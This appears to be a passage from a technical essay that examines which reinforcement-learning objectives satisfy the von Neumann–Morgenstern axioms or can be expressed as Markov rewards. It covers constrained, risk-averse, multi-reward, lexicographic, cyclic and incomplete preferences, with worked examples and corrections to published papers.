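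Let A be an even toss between RL and RR, and let B be LL for certain. A has expected totals of ½ for the first reward and 0 for the second, which meet the constraint. B has totals of 1 and −1, which do not, so A ranks higher. Mixing each evenly with RR gives totals of ¼ and ½ for the mixture with A, and ½ and 0 for the mixture with B. Both mixtures meet the constraint, but the one with B ranks higher because it earns more of the first reward. This reversal violates independence.

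Bowling and colleagues also give an example that violates continuity, but it contains a misprint. They keep A, let B be an even toss between LR and RR, and choose RR as C, which they describe as breaking the constraint. But RR earns 1 under the second reward, so it meets the constraint and ties with B, and continuity holds trivially. The example works if C is LL instead. B has totals of 0 and 0, so A ≻ B ≻ C. A mixture of A and C that gives A with probability p has a second total of −(1−p). For every p below 1, the mixture breaks the constraint and ranks below B. At p = 1 it is A and ranks above B, so no value of p produces the tie with B that continuity requires.

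No trajectory utility can make the best permitted lotteries the only optimal ones. While meeting the constraint, the agent can earn at most ½ of the first reward, for example with A. The expected utility of A is the average of the utilities of RL and RR, so A can be optimal only if RL is optimal too, and RL on its own breaks the constraint. For example, if we add half of the second reward to the first, LL, RL and RR all score ½, so A is optimal, but so is RL.

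### Two kinds of risk aversion

A designer may prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing, although the second earns 5.5 on average. Skalse and Abate use these numbers to introduce risk-sensitive objectives in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. Economists usually model this risk aversion with a concave function of the payoff. With a square root, the reliable policy scores √5, or about 2.24, and the gamble scores half of √11, or about 1.66.

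An agent that maximises the expected square root of its return is cautious about risk, and its preferences obey the four axioms because the square root of the return is a utility over trajectories. This objective generally can't be expressed as a Markov reward, because whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on what the agent has already earned, as it did for the coin collector.

Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards with the same discount factor γ ≥ ½ rank all sequences of states and actions identically by return, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So no Markov reward has a return equal to the logarithm of another reward's return, or to any other standard risk-averse function of it, unless that other return is the same for every sequence.

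Ties between action sequences can constrain the relative sizes of rewards. Suppose three actions in a one-state environment earn 0, 1 and 2, and γ = ½. Taking the best action once and the worst forever after gives a discounted return of 2, and so does taking the middle action forever. Any other reward function that produces the same ranking with the same γ must preserve this tie, so it must give the middle action a reward exactly halfway between the other two.

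Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs γ ≥ ½, but it does need some lower limit. With γ = 0.1, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 rank all sequences by the first action at which they differ, because later rewards can never make up the difference. Rewards of 0, 1 and 3 give the same ranking, but neither return is a multiple of the other plus a constant. This exception matters little in practice, since practitioners typically use discount factors of 0.9 or more.

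The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that are impossible in a particular environment. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one history leads to each state, any function of the return can be the return of some other reward. Skalse and Abate give less weight to this case because constructing that reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would not carry over to a different one. The theorem also depends on a constant discount factor, whereas the exponential utility considered earlier had a reward whose multiplier varied by transition.

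Another common way to express caution is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. This objective violates independence. Suppose the multiple is 1. A fair toss between 0 and 2 has mean 1 and variance 1, so it scores 0, the same as a certain 0. Independence then requires a 50–50 mixture of the toss and the certain 0 to score 0 as well. But the mixture gives 2 with probability ¼ and 0 otherwise, so its mean is ½, its variance is ¾, and it scores −¼.

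A penalty on the variance of the return violates independence because mixing two lotteries with different means adds variance. If the means differ by d and the weights are w and 1−w, the variance of the mixture exceeds the weighted average of the two variances by w(1−w)d². A penalty on the expected square of the return has no such term and obeys independence, because it applies to each trajectory separately.

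Bowling and colleagues explain the problem with the variance penalty differently. In their example, the agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty is more than twice the variance, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. An agent that can't remember the first reward can't do this. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to a violation of their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, and say that adding the first reward to the state solves it.

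This is right about the best policy. Once the state includes the first reward, the designer can simply reward the agent for choosing its opposite. But memory does not repair the ranking. Let the multiple be 4, and consider agents that always choose 1 after a 0, and choose 1 with probability q after a 1. The scores for three values of q are:

| q | Mean total | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
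| ½ | 1.25 | 0.1875 | 0.5 |
| ¾ | 1.375 | 0.234 | 0.4375 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Under any Markov reward on the enlarged state, expected return is linear in q, so if q = ½ and q = 1 give the same expected return, q = ¾ must give it too. Independence fails even over complete histories, so adding more history to the state cannot help.

Apart from its problem with mixtures, the variance penalty can rank a gamble below a certain return even when the gamble can never do worse. With a multiple of 1, a fair toss between 0 and 4 has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, so it scores −2 and ranks below a certain 0. The objective is at fault here rather than the axiom, since few people would defend that preference and a designer who wants caution can use a concave function of the return instead.

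### Several rewards and one ranking

Many tasks involve more than one reward. A delivery robot may have one for speed and another for energy use, and the designer needs a rule that turns the expected returns J₁, …, Jₖ into a single ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate prove that if some Markov reward produces the ranking, then a weighted sum of the original rewards,

R = w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ,

also produces it. Any criterion that doesn't amount to a fixed weighting therefore has no Markov reward.

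The theorem assumes that a criterion ranks two policies equally whenever they have the same k expected returns. Skalse and Abate don't state this explicitly in their definition of a criterion, but without this assumption a criterion could ignore all k rewards and rank policies by an unrelated reward.

The proof uses the polytope H of occupancy measures. Suppose a Markov reward R with value J produces the ranking. If a small change to an occupancy measure in the interior of H leaves J₁, …, Jₖ the same, the new policy ties with the old one, so J must stay the same too. All these values are linear in the occupancy measure, and a linear function that stays fixed whenever k others do is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. The constant does not affect the ranking, so a weighted sum of J₁, …, Jₖ also produces it.

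Skalse and Abate compare the theorem to one that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 about combining the preferences of a group. Harsanyi assumed that each individual, and the group as a whole, maximises expected utility. If the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, up to a constant. In the RL version, each reward corresponds to an individual. Harsanyi's theorem, like the VNM theorem, applies to all lotteries over finitely many outcomes, so it does not cover this case directly.

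In both theorems, the weights may be negative. To rule this out, we must also require that if one policy does at least as well as another on every reward, it ranks at least as high.

The theorem rules out several popular criteria, including lexicographic priority and what Skalse and Abate call MaxMin, which ranks policies by the lowest of their expected returns. MaxMin fails in the same way as the earlier worst-case objective for an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in. Suppose an agent in a one-state environment can take action a, which earns 1 of the first reward, or action b, which earns 1 of the second. Always taking the same action scores 0, but choosing by a fair coin toss at every step earns half the maximum of each reward. MaxMin therefore prefers the coin toss to either action alone, which breaks independence over visits.

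According to Skalse and Abate, MaxMin can be represented by a Markov reward only if the same reward gives the lowest return for every policy. But such a representation also exists when the returns all rank the policies identically, because their minimum then gives the same ranking. For example, if J₂ = 2J₁ − ½ and J₁ ranges from 0 to 1, J₂ is lower for some policies and J₁ for others, but J₁, J₂ and their minimum all rank the policies the same way.

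Their explanation of why MaxMin fails also needs correcting. They suggest that the best policy may need memory, because the best choice may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already received. But memory never improves the MaxMin score. The score depends only on expected returns, and for every policy with memory, some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure and therefore the same expected returns.

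The explanation fits a different objective, which takes the lower of the two returns in each run and then averages over runs. With γ = ½, taking a once and then b forever gives a return of 1 for both rewards, so the objective's value is 1. A stationary policy that takes a with probability p has value 2p(1−p), which is at most ½. This objective is a trajectory utility and obeys the VNM axioms, while MaxMin does not, although a designer might describe both as prioritising the lower return.

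Two other criteria, MaxSat and ConSat, use thresholds. MaxSat counts how many rewards reach their targets in expectation. It takes only finitely many values, whereas any Markov reward that distinguishes between policies takes a continuum of values, so no Markov reward can express MaxSat unless it ranks all policies equally. ConSat ranks policies by J₁ when J₁ is below a limit and by J₂ otherwise. A Markov reward would have to rank policies as J₁ does below the limit and, because its value is linear in the visits, above the limit too. ConSat therefore has a Markov reward only if J₁ and J₂ rank policies the same way, or if the limit makes one of them irrelevant.

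### Instructions about what could happen

Some instructions concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks and give the example of telling an agent to always be able to return to its starting state. The agent never has to return, so a record of where it went does not show whether it obeyed.

Skalse and Abate formalise such tasks with a reward R(s, a, τ) that depends on the state, the action and the environment's transition probabilities τ. An agent might earn 1 for reaching a goal and lose 1 for entering any state from which it cannot get back. In a single environment τ is fixed, so this is an ordinary Markov reward. They prove that no single Markov reward ranks policies correctly in every environment, except when every effect of τ on the ranking is one that an ordinary reward could match.

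Suppose a robot is told to make sure it can always get back into the house, and it goes out into the garden and stays there. In one house the door opens from both sides, and in another it locks behind the robot. The robot passes through the same states and takes the same actions in both houses, but it has obeyed the instruction only in the first.

The instruction conflicts with an assumption about outcomes, but it violates no VNM axiom in either house. Bowling and colleagues require a goal to be a preference over histories that does not refer to the environment, so it would have to rank the robot's history the same way in both houses. Linear temporal logic has the same limitation, because its formulas only describe what happens along one trajectory. Computation tree logic, a related language, can describe which continuations are possible.

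Skalse and Abate don't think that a separate reward for each environment is good enough. The designer would have to list every state from which the agent can return, which requires a model that RL is supposed to do without. A program could make the list using a simulator, but the list might be wrong outside it. That possible error is also the main reason for wanting modal instructions. If the simulator understated the risk, an agent that avoids states from which danger is close has some margin that an agent avoiding only the dangerous states lacks.

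### Seventeen ways to state an objective

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of stating an objective. One way is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ordering of stationary policies that the other can. They settle all 289 ordered pairs. Sorted by how they compare with trajectory utilities, the 17 fall into these groups:

| Compared with trajectory utilities | Ways of stating an objective |
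|---|---|
| Less expressive | Markov rewards; limit-average rewards; linear temporal logic; reward machines |
| Equally expressive | Trajectory utilities themselves; the expectation of a function of one return; the expectation of a function of several returns |
| Neither more nor less expressive | A function of one expected return; Markov rewards with a term for the policy's randomness |
| More expressive | Functions of several expected returns, of occupancy measures, of trajectory lotteries or of policies; orderings of any of these four |

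The second row implies that a single Markov reward, with a suitable function of its return, can express any trajectory utility. The proof uses a reward and discount factor that give every trajectory a different return. In the button environment, if a press earns 1, a wait earns 0 and γ = 0.1, then pressing, waiting and pressing twice gives a return that begins 1.011. Each digit shows whether the agent pressed or waited at that step, so a function of the return can assign any utility to any trajectory.

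Such a function may jump sharply between neighbouring returns, and Subramani and colleagues point out that computers cannot store returns precisely enough to use it. The result therefore has little bearing on ordinary risk aversion, where the function is smooth and the return is meaningful to the designer. They suggest repeating the comparison with restrictions, such as requiring continuous functions or limiting the number of rewards.

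The threshold objective and the penalty on randomness belong to the third row. Neither has a trajectory utility, but each uses only one expected return or one extra term, so it cannot express many objectives that trajectory utilities can. The last row contains the most expressive methods, and Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise the most general of them efficiently. If one method can express an ordering that another cannot, it still can when policies may depend on history. But some of the positive results do not carry over, and the comparison for history-dependent policies is incomplete.

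### The case for independence from choices over time

Whether an objective is expressible and whether anyone should want it are separate questions. The best-known argument against wanting objectives that violate independence comes from the economist Peter Hammond, published in 1988. It concerns decision trees, in which choices alternate with chance events, and it relies on two requirements. Consequentialism, in Hammond's sense, requires each choice to depend only on what can still happen, not on branches that chance has closed off. Dynamic consistency requires people to carry out the plan they judged best at the start. Anyone who meets both requirements in every decision tree must satisfy independence.

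Otherwise, Bowling and colleagues' constrained agent can lose reward by abandoning its own plan. Suppose a fair coin is tossed first. On tails the agent must take RR, and on heads it can choose between LL and A, which gives RL or RR with equal probability. Before the toss, the best plan is to take LL on heads, which gives expected totals of ½ for the first reward and 0 for the second. But if heads comes up and the agent considers only what can still happen, LL breaks the constraint, so it takes A. Calculated before the toss, the expected totals under this rule are ¼ and ½. Both plans meet the constraint, but the ag​ent expects only half as much of the first reward under the second.

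In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), Mark Machina accepts dynamic consistency but rejects consequentialism. He argues that a risk someone has borne can still matter after it has passed. In one example, a parent has one treat and two children. The parent is indifferent between giving it to one child or the other, but strictly prefers to toss a coin. After the toss, the losing child asks for another toss, pointing out that the parent still prefers a toss to giving the treat to the winner. The parent refuses, because the child has already had a fair chance. The parent's preference for the coin toss violates independence, yet the parent carries out the plan and would gain nothing by reconsidering.

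The parent's preferences match the MaxMin objective, with one reward for each child. The economist Peter Diamond raised a similar objection to Harsanyi's theorem in 1967, arguing that a group may care about giving everyone a fair chance as well as the final outcome. This is a serious reason to doubt independence over trajectory lotteries. Unlike the variance penalty, a preference for the coin doesn't lead the parent to reject an option that could only turn out better.

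Hammond's argument seems weaker against a ranking of policies than against a person who makes decisions one at a time, because a policy is a complete plan. If the designer chooses the best policy for the constrained task and the agent follows it, the agent takes LL on heads and never reconsiders. Dynamic consistency then holds, and only consequentialism fails.

Giving up consequentialism still creates a problem for many RL algorithms. They find the best continuation from each state and build the policy from those continuations, so they would choose A on heads. The right choice also depends on how the agent reached the state. If the agent had started there, with no coin toss and no chance of RR to make up for LL, it would have to choose A. An algorithm for constrained tasks must therefore account for the starting distribution.

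Whether the constrained objective is reasonable depends on what the constraint is for. If the second reward measures average energy use across a fleet, a run that uses little can fairly offset one that uses too much. If it measures harm to whoever is present, good behaviour on tails does not help the person present when the coin lands heads and the agent takes LL. In that case, the designer should probably apply the limit to every run. Only RR for certain would then be acceptable in the four-history example, and a trajectory utility can express that.

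The dispute also arises over whether one reward is enough. David Silver and colleagues argued that maximising reward is enough to drive most intelligent behaviour. In 2022, Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied that scalar reward is insufficient for developing and aligning artificial general intelligence. Using several rewards does not by itself conflict with the axioms, since a designer may keep them separate only because the right weights are unknown or may change. It does conflict when the rule for combining them is not a fixed weighting. Bowling and colleagues accept that several rewards can then express more than a single reward can, but note that this violates at least one of their five axioms.

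Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people's choices often violate the VNM axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, and that their theorem assumes goals that people can express rationally. This reply works for mistakes that people would correct on reflection, but not for the parent, who may understand the axiom and still want to toss the coin.

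### Describing the outcomes more richly

Defenders of independence can also accept the parent's preference and deny that it violates the axiom. On this view, "the first child gets the treat after a fair toss" and "the first child gets the treat because the parent chose that child" are different outcomes. If the outcome with the toss has a higher utility, a parent who maximises expected utility will toss the coin.

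The same reply applies to an example by Maurice Allais from 1953. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Independence forbids this combination, because the two choices differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, which brings $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. But someone who gives up a certain million and ends with nothing may feel regret that someone who ends with nothing in the second choice does not. If nothing with regret is a different outcome from nothing without it, the preferences no longer violate independence.

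Describing outcomes in more detail can make the axioms less restrictive, depending on what we add. Bowling and colleagues add a record of past events for the agent that receives a random first reward. Anyone can check that record against what happened, and independence still excludes the threshold objective, MaxMin and the variance penalty, because these break it even when the outcomes are complete trajectories.

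If the description of an outcome includes what could have happened, it can account for modal instructions and regret, but the utility then depends on the environment as well as on the run. A preference learned in one environment may be of little use for predicting preferences in another.

If outcomes also include the policy itself, or the probabilities it uses, the utility can be whatever score the designer gives each policy, just as when the outcomes are simply policies. Even the threshold objective and MaxMin then maximise expected utility, so the designer can no longer use the theorem to tell which rankings are irrational.

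The philosopher John Broome proposed in 1991 that we may treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This limit lets the parent distinguish a fair toss from favouritism and stops people from inventing distinctions to excuse any choice. But someone has to judge which distinctions are rational before applying the axioms, so the axioms cannot settle whether fairness is a good reason to toss the coin.

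The theorem's requirement of preferences over all lotteries also becomes harder to meet. If "the first child gets the treat after a fair toss" is an outcome, the parent must be able to rank a lottery that gives that outcome with certainty. No such lottery can exist, because a fair toss gives the second child the treat half the time.

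## What survives when continuity or independence is dropped

Redescribing the outcomes saves the axioms by changing what they apply to. We can instead drop an axiom and see how much of the theory remains. Continuity is a natural one to drop first, because the eater with a dangerous chocolate allergy violates it without seeming confused. *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) reports a suspicion that economists assume continuity more for mathematical convenience than because people obey it.

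### Utilities in order of priority

In 1954, Melvin Hausner showed that preferences over lotteries on n outcomes satisfy the three axioms other than continuity (completeness, transitivity and independence) if and only if there are utility functions u₁, …, u_K, with K at most n − 1, such that A ≽ B exactly when A's list of expected utilities is at least as high as B's in lexicographic order. As in alphabetical order, the first entry in which two lists differ decides which is higher. When K = 1, this is the representation in the VNM theorem.

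Blume and colleagues give the example of an investor who minimises the chance of bankruptcy and, among gambles with the same chance of it, maximises expected wealth. Here u₁ is 0 for bankruptcy and 1 for everything else, and u₂ is wealth.

Their proof sketch represents each strict preference A ≻ B as a direction, the list of differences between the two lotteries' probabilities. By independence, these directions form a convex cone that does not contain zero. A standard theorem about separating convex sets then gives a linear function u₁ that is never negative on the cone and positive on part of it. The directions on which u₁ is zero form a cone with fewer dimensions, and the same theorem gives u₂ for those. Lotteries over n outcomes have n − 1 dimensions, so the process stops after at most n − 1 rounds.

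A single number cannot replace a list of utilities compared in order of priority. Suppose a delivery robot can reach a customer by a slow bridge or a faster road. Its owner always prefers a smaller chance of a crash and, when the chances are equal, prefers the road. For each probability p below 1, consider two lotteries in which the robot crashes with probability p and otherwise takes the road in one and the bridge in the other. A real-valued score would have to be higher for the road lottery, leaving an interval between the two scores. The intervals for different values of p cannot overlap, because both lotteries with the smaller chance of a crash must score higher than both with the larger chance. Each interval would therefore contain a different rational number, which is impossible because there are uncountably many values of p and only countably many rational numbers. This rules out every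 real-valued score, whether or not it is an expectation.

### Rewards that are vectors

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman extend Hausner's theorem to sequences of events. They add memorylessness, the axiom that a shared past does not change the ranking of futures, in a form that allows terminal events, after which all futures are equally good. The utility then satisfies

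u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)·u(τ),

where e is an event, τ is the sequence that follows it, and u and r are vectors with d entries. Γ(e) is a d × d matrix that takes the place of the discount. It is zero for a terminal event. For any other event it has positive numbers on the diagonal and zeros above it.

The argument is the same as for scalar rewards, except that we can change a lexicographic utility in more ways than a VNM utility without changing the ranking. We can rescale each level, add constants, and add any multiple of a higher-priority level to a lower one. The last change preserves the ranking because the lower level only matters when the higher ones tie. If putting e in front of every sequence preserves the ranking, it can only change u in these ways, which determines the form of Γ(e).

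The theorem states that d is finite, but its axioms do not guarantee this. Hausner's bound requires finitely many outcomes, and even a single event produces infinitely many sequences. Suppose the only event is a, and let aⁿ stand for n repetitions of it. We can rank any two different lotteries by finding the smallest n for which they give aⁿ different probabilities and preferring the lottery that gives it the higher one. This ranking is complete and transitive. Mixing both lotteries with a third multiplies every difference by the same positive factor, so independence holds. Adding an a to the front of every sequence shifts every difference by one place, so memorylessness holds too. But even a tiny chance of getting a rather than aa outweighs a near-certainty of getting aa rather than aaa, and the same is true at each later step. Each step therefore needs its own level, so no finite number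 of levels is enough.

Blume and colleagues note that infinitely many outcomes may require infinitely many levels. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas prove in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* (2017) that the levels can have any order, including that of the rational numbers, where there is another level between any two.

An extra axiom can restore a bound on d, the number of levels in the lexicographic utility. Nakamura (2000), in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility*, assumes that there is no chain of more than n preferences in which each infinitely outweighs the next, and shows that n levels are then enough. Temporal γ-indifference also keeps d finite if there are finitely many events, because it makes each sequence's utility a weighted sum of the utilities of single events.

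### One infinitely bad outcome

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* also gives a condition under which exactly two levels are enough. Under its Safety First axiom, one outcome is a disaster and the others are safe. For any lotteries A and B over safe outcomes and any probability ε > 0, B must be strictly better than a lottery that gives the disaster with probability ε and A otherwise. Continuity still holds among safe lotteries, so these have an ordinary utility u′. A safe outcome o then has utility (0, u′(o)), and the disaster has utility (−1, 0).

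For an event that does not end the run, the recursion becomes

u(e·τ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ))·r(e) + γ(e)·u₂(τ)).

If τ is uncertain, 1 + u₁ is the probability that the rest of the run is safe. A reward therefore counts only in runs that avoid the disaster.

Suppose the robot makes two deliveries and rewards are not discounted. On each delivery, it earns 1 for taking the bridge, 2 for the road, and 5 for a tunnel, but the tunnel has a 1% chance of causing a crash, which ends the run.

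| Plan | Probability of a crash | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| Road, road | 0 | 4 |
| Bridge, bridge | 0 | 2 |
| Road, tunnel | 0.01 | 6.93 |
| Tunnel, tunnel | 0.0199 | 9.801 |

The recursion gives the third row by starting from the last delivery, where the tunnel yields (−0.01, 0.99 × 5) = (−0.01, 4.95). Putting the road in front leaves the first entry unchanged and makes the second 0.99 × 2 + 4.95 = 6.93. The table lists the plans from best to worst. The robot uses the road twice, and the second utility affects only the choice between road and bridge.

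A large finite penalty comes close to this. Subtracting 500 times the probability of a crash from the second utility gives scores of 4, 2, 1.93 and −0.149, and it also ranks the other deterministic plans correctly. But a robot that takes the road for the first delivery, then the road or the tunnel with equal probability for the second, scores about 2.97. That is above "bridge, bridge", although the robot sometimes crashes. A larger penalty corrects this case but fails for a robot that takes the tunnel less often. The penalty needed also depends on the environment. If the tunnel's risk were one in a million, the penalty would have to be about 5 million to rank even the four plans in the table correctly.

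Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, proves a counterpart of this theorem for infinitely good outcomes, with Pascal's wager as the historical example, and also shows that one number is enough if the scale includes infinite numbers. For the robot, this amounts to an infinite penalty.

I doubt that many designers want Safety First literally. A person who drives across town to buy a cheaper kettle accepts a slightly higher chance of dying on the way, and few people would call that irrational. In most environments every policy carries some risk, and exact ties in risk are rare, so the second utility would hardly ever decide anything. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* concedes that objectives that nobody may trade off could be uncommon in practice. Some algorithms count any policy within some margin of the lowest possible risk as safe enough, but this turns the first priority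 back into a constraint, which violates independence.

### Optimal policies with ranked priorities

With an ordinary discounted reward, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every starting state. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* proves the same for lexicographic rewards when every diagonal entry of Γ is below 1. The proof proceeds one reward at a time, keeping only the actions in each state that are optimal for the first reward, then solving the smaller problem that remains for the second. In constrained problems, however, the best policy may have to randomise, and the best stationary policy may depend on the starting distribution.

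Maximising the first reward selects a face of H, the polytope of occupancy measures. Maximising the second selects a face of that face, and so on. The last face contains a corner of H, and every corner of H is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy, so at least one deterministic policy is optimal. A constraint cuts through H and can create new corners that belong to randomised policies, so the only optimal policies may be randomised.

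Hausner's theorem also applies to H. If a policy ordering treats policies with equal visits as equally good and obeys independence over visits, but not continuity, it ranks policies lexicographically by a list of Markov rewards. The list needs no more rewards than H has dimensions.

The result about optimal policies does not cover the paper's own safety case. The theorem requires the upper-left entry of Γ to be below 1, but under Safety First it must equal 1, because a later disaster is just as bad as an early one. The conclusion still holds in this case if running forever without a disaster counts as safe and the second reward has a discount below 1. The level-by-level argument still works because a policy that always takes an action with the lowest achievable risk achieves that risk.

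Without continuity, an optimal policy may not exist. Suppose an agent can wait in a room or leave it. Its first priority is to leave eventually, and its second is to collect a discounted reward for each step it waits. Waiting one step longer before leaving is always better, but waiting forever fails the first priority. No policy is optimal, although these preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence.

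### An optimal policy without a reward function

*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, a 2023 paper by Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, also weakens independence. Its framework, the direct preference process, has finitely many observations and actions, a fixed episode length, an environment whose responses may depend on the whole history, and, instead of a reward, a preference relation over lotteries on complete trajectories. A policy is optimal if, after every history that can occur, following it is at least as good as following any other policy.

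Completeness and transitivity alone do not guarantee that such a policy exists. The constrained agent from the coin-toss example has none, because LL on heads is best before the toss but A is best after it. The paper's counterexample has the same structure. Someone wants to use a certain action as little as possible, unless the lottery is sure to begin with a particular first step, in which case they want to use it as much as possible. Before the episode the first step is uncertain, so the best plan never uses the action, but if that step occurs, the best continuation does use it.

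The missing condition, which the paper calls consistency, is the left-to-right half of independence. If one lottery is at least as good as another, it remains so when both are mixed with a third in the same proportions. If the preferences are complete, transitive and consistent over lotteries on the trajectories that can occur, some deterministic policy is optimal. We can find it by working backwards. At the last step, we choose after each history an action whose lottery is at least as good as the alternatives. We then move back one step and choose again, keeping the continuations already chosen. Consistency ensures that substituting a better continuation never makes an earlier lottery worse. When a reward generates the preferences, this procedure reduces to the equations that RL algorithms use to compute optimal values.

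Continuity plays no part in this argument, and neither does the other half of independence. The paper illustrates the point with an objective for unacceptable risks. Applied to the robot, it scores a plan by its expected reward if a crash is impossible, and by −eᵖ if a crash has probability p above 0. (The paper lets any number β below all the utilities multiply eᵖ, but β has to be negative, since otherwise a larger risk would score higher.)

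"Road, road" scores 4 and "bridge, bridge" scores 2, but if we mix each with a 1% chance of a crash, both score about −1.01. The right-to-left half of independence therefore fails. Continuity also fails, because no mixture of "road, road" and a certain crash scores 2. By the VNM theorem, no reward, even one that depends on the whole history, represents these preferences. They still have a numerical score and an optimal policy. The lexicographic owner's preferences satisfy independence in full but have no numerical score.

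The fixed episode length matters because without it the agent in the waiting room example could wait forever, and then no policy would be optimal even though the agent's preferences are consistent.

The optimal policy may also have to remember the whole history. The paper gives conditions under which a summary of the history is enough. The summary must determine the probabilities of the next observation, and the summary, next action and next observation must together determine the next summary. The preferences must be complete, transitive and consistent. They must also depend only on how often each summary occurs with each action, though the designer may choose how to weight different time steps. Under these conditions, some optimal policy uses only the current summary and the time step. Two rewards in lexicographic order can satisfy the conditions, so the theorem is not limited to preferences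 given by a single reward.

### Preferences that form a cycle

The pairwise margins of Colaço Carr and colleagues can violate transitivity too, so there may be no ranking of policies. Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each user's ranking is transitive. If three users rank three behaviours as ABC, BCA and CAB, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

In this framework, which the paper calls the Markov decision contest, a policy is optimal if its expected margin against every other policy is at least zero. Finding an optimal policy amounts to solving a game in which two players each choose a policy and one player's gain is the other's loss. Swapping the players changes the sign of the result, so the value of the game is zero. In a unichain environment, some stationary policy guarantees at least this value, even against history-dependent opponents whose long-run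 frequencies exist.

The paper also shows how to compute one in polynomial time, as is possible with an ordinary reward. It describes the polytope of long-run visits by its equations, which gives a linear program with only 81 variables and 141 constraints for 20 states and three actions. Treating every deterministic policy as a separate move would make the game enormous.

For larger problems, the paper proposes an algorithm called Hedged Policy Iteration. In each round, the algorithm computes the current policy's visits and uses them as the opponent. It then estimates each action's long-run gain against that opponent and raises the probability of the actions that gain most. With cyclic preferences, the successive policies can cycle without settling, so the algorithm returns a stationary policy whose visits are the average over all rounds. If the environment is also aperiodic, which excludes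 fixed rhythms such as the cleaning robot's alternation between rooms, the largest margin by which any policy can beat the returned one shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds.

Colaço Carr and colleagues compared two neural-network versions of the algorithm with an earlier method, Self-Play Preference Optimization, on 13 simulated movement tasks, with ten runs each. Eleven tasks had an ordinary reward, which they converted into margins, and two had cyclic preferences. One version learned clearly more efficiently than the earlier method on six of the eleven tasks and the other on seven, and each was clearly worse on one. Both did better on the two cyclic tasks. Part of the advantage comes from more detailed feedback, since the earlier method receives a signal only at the end of an episode. When they averaged the feedback over longer stretches, performance fell on most tasks.

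When preferences are cyclic, an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats, but it may not beat any other policy either, as the top option in a ranking beats everything ranked below it. In one of the cyclic tasks, a simulated walker prefers height to speed, speed to stability and stability to height, and the optimal policy spends a third of its time on each. If the three preferences are equally strong, this policy ties with every other policy, including one that always puts height first. The height-first policy is not optimal, because a policy that always puts stability first beats it.

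### Preferences that leave policies unranked

Completeness is the remaining axiom to drop. McCarthy and colleagues point out that von Neumann and Morgenstern found it "very dubious". Suppose a designer thinks the penalty for an hour's delay should be between 1 and 3 units, and prefers one policy to another only if it does at least as well at every penalty in that range. Some policies are then incomparable, which differs from being tied because slightly improving one of them would break a tie but may leave them incomparable.

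Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that a utility function can still exist without completeness, given independence and a form of continuity. If A ≻ B, then A has the higher expected utility, and if A ~ B, their expected utilities are equal. But A can have the higher expected utility without being preferred, because the two lotteries may be incomparable. For the designer, setting the cost of delay at 2 gives such a function, and the designer strictly prefers no other policy to one that maximises it. Recovering the designer's full preferences requires a family of utilities, one for each cost in the designer's range, with A ≽ B when every utility in the family ranks A at least as high as B.

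McCarthy and colleagues prove that if we drop continuity as well, a family of lexicographic utilities can play the same role. They also warn against dropping completeness without changing continuity. Versions of continuity that are equivalent for complete preferences are not equivalent for incomplete ones, and some natural pairs of them, combined with independence, imply completeness.

### What each weakening keeps

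A ranking that violates independence can still have an optimal stationary policy. The polytope of discounted visits is closed and bounded, so any continuous function of the visits reaches its maximum at some point in the polytope, and some stationary policy produces the visits at that point. For example, MaxMin always has an optimal stationary policy for a given starting distribution, though that policy may have to randomise. But without independence we cannot in general find such a policy by working backwards, as we saw with the constrained agent's coin toss.

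The table below covers lexicographic and constrained rewards only with discounting, and incomplete preferences only when Markov rewards generate them.

| Preferences | Axioms given up | Numerical score | Optimal policy | Stationary optimal policy | Recursive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic rewards | Continuity | No, a list of scores | Yes, from every state | Yes, deterministic | Yes, one level at a time |
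| Consistent preferences, fixed-length episodes | Continuity and half of independence | Sometimes | Yes, after every history | Not always | Yes, by comparing lotteries |
| Constrained rewards | Continuity and independence | Yes | For a given start | Yes, but may randomise | Not in general |
| Pairwise margins, unichain environment | Transitivity and independence | Not in general | One that nothing beats | Yes, but may randomise | For evaluating a policy |
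| Incomplete preferences | Completeness | In one direction | One to which nothing is preferred | Yes, deterministic | Yes, using the score |
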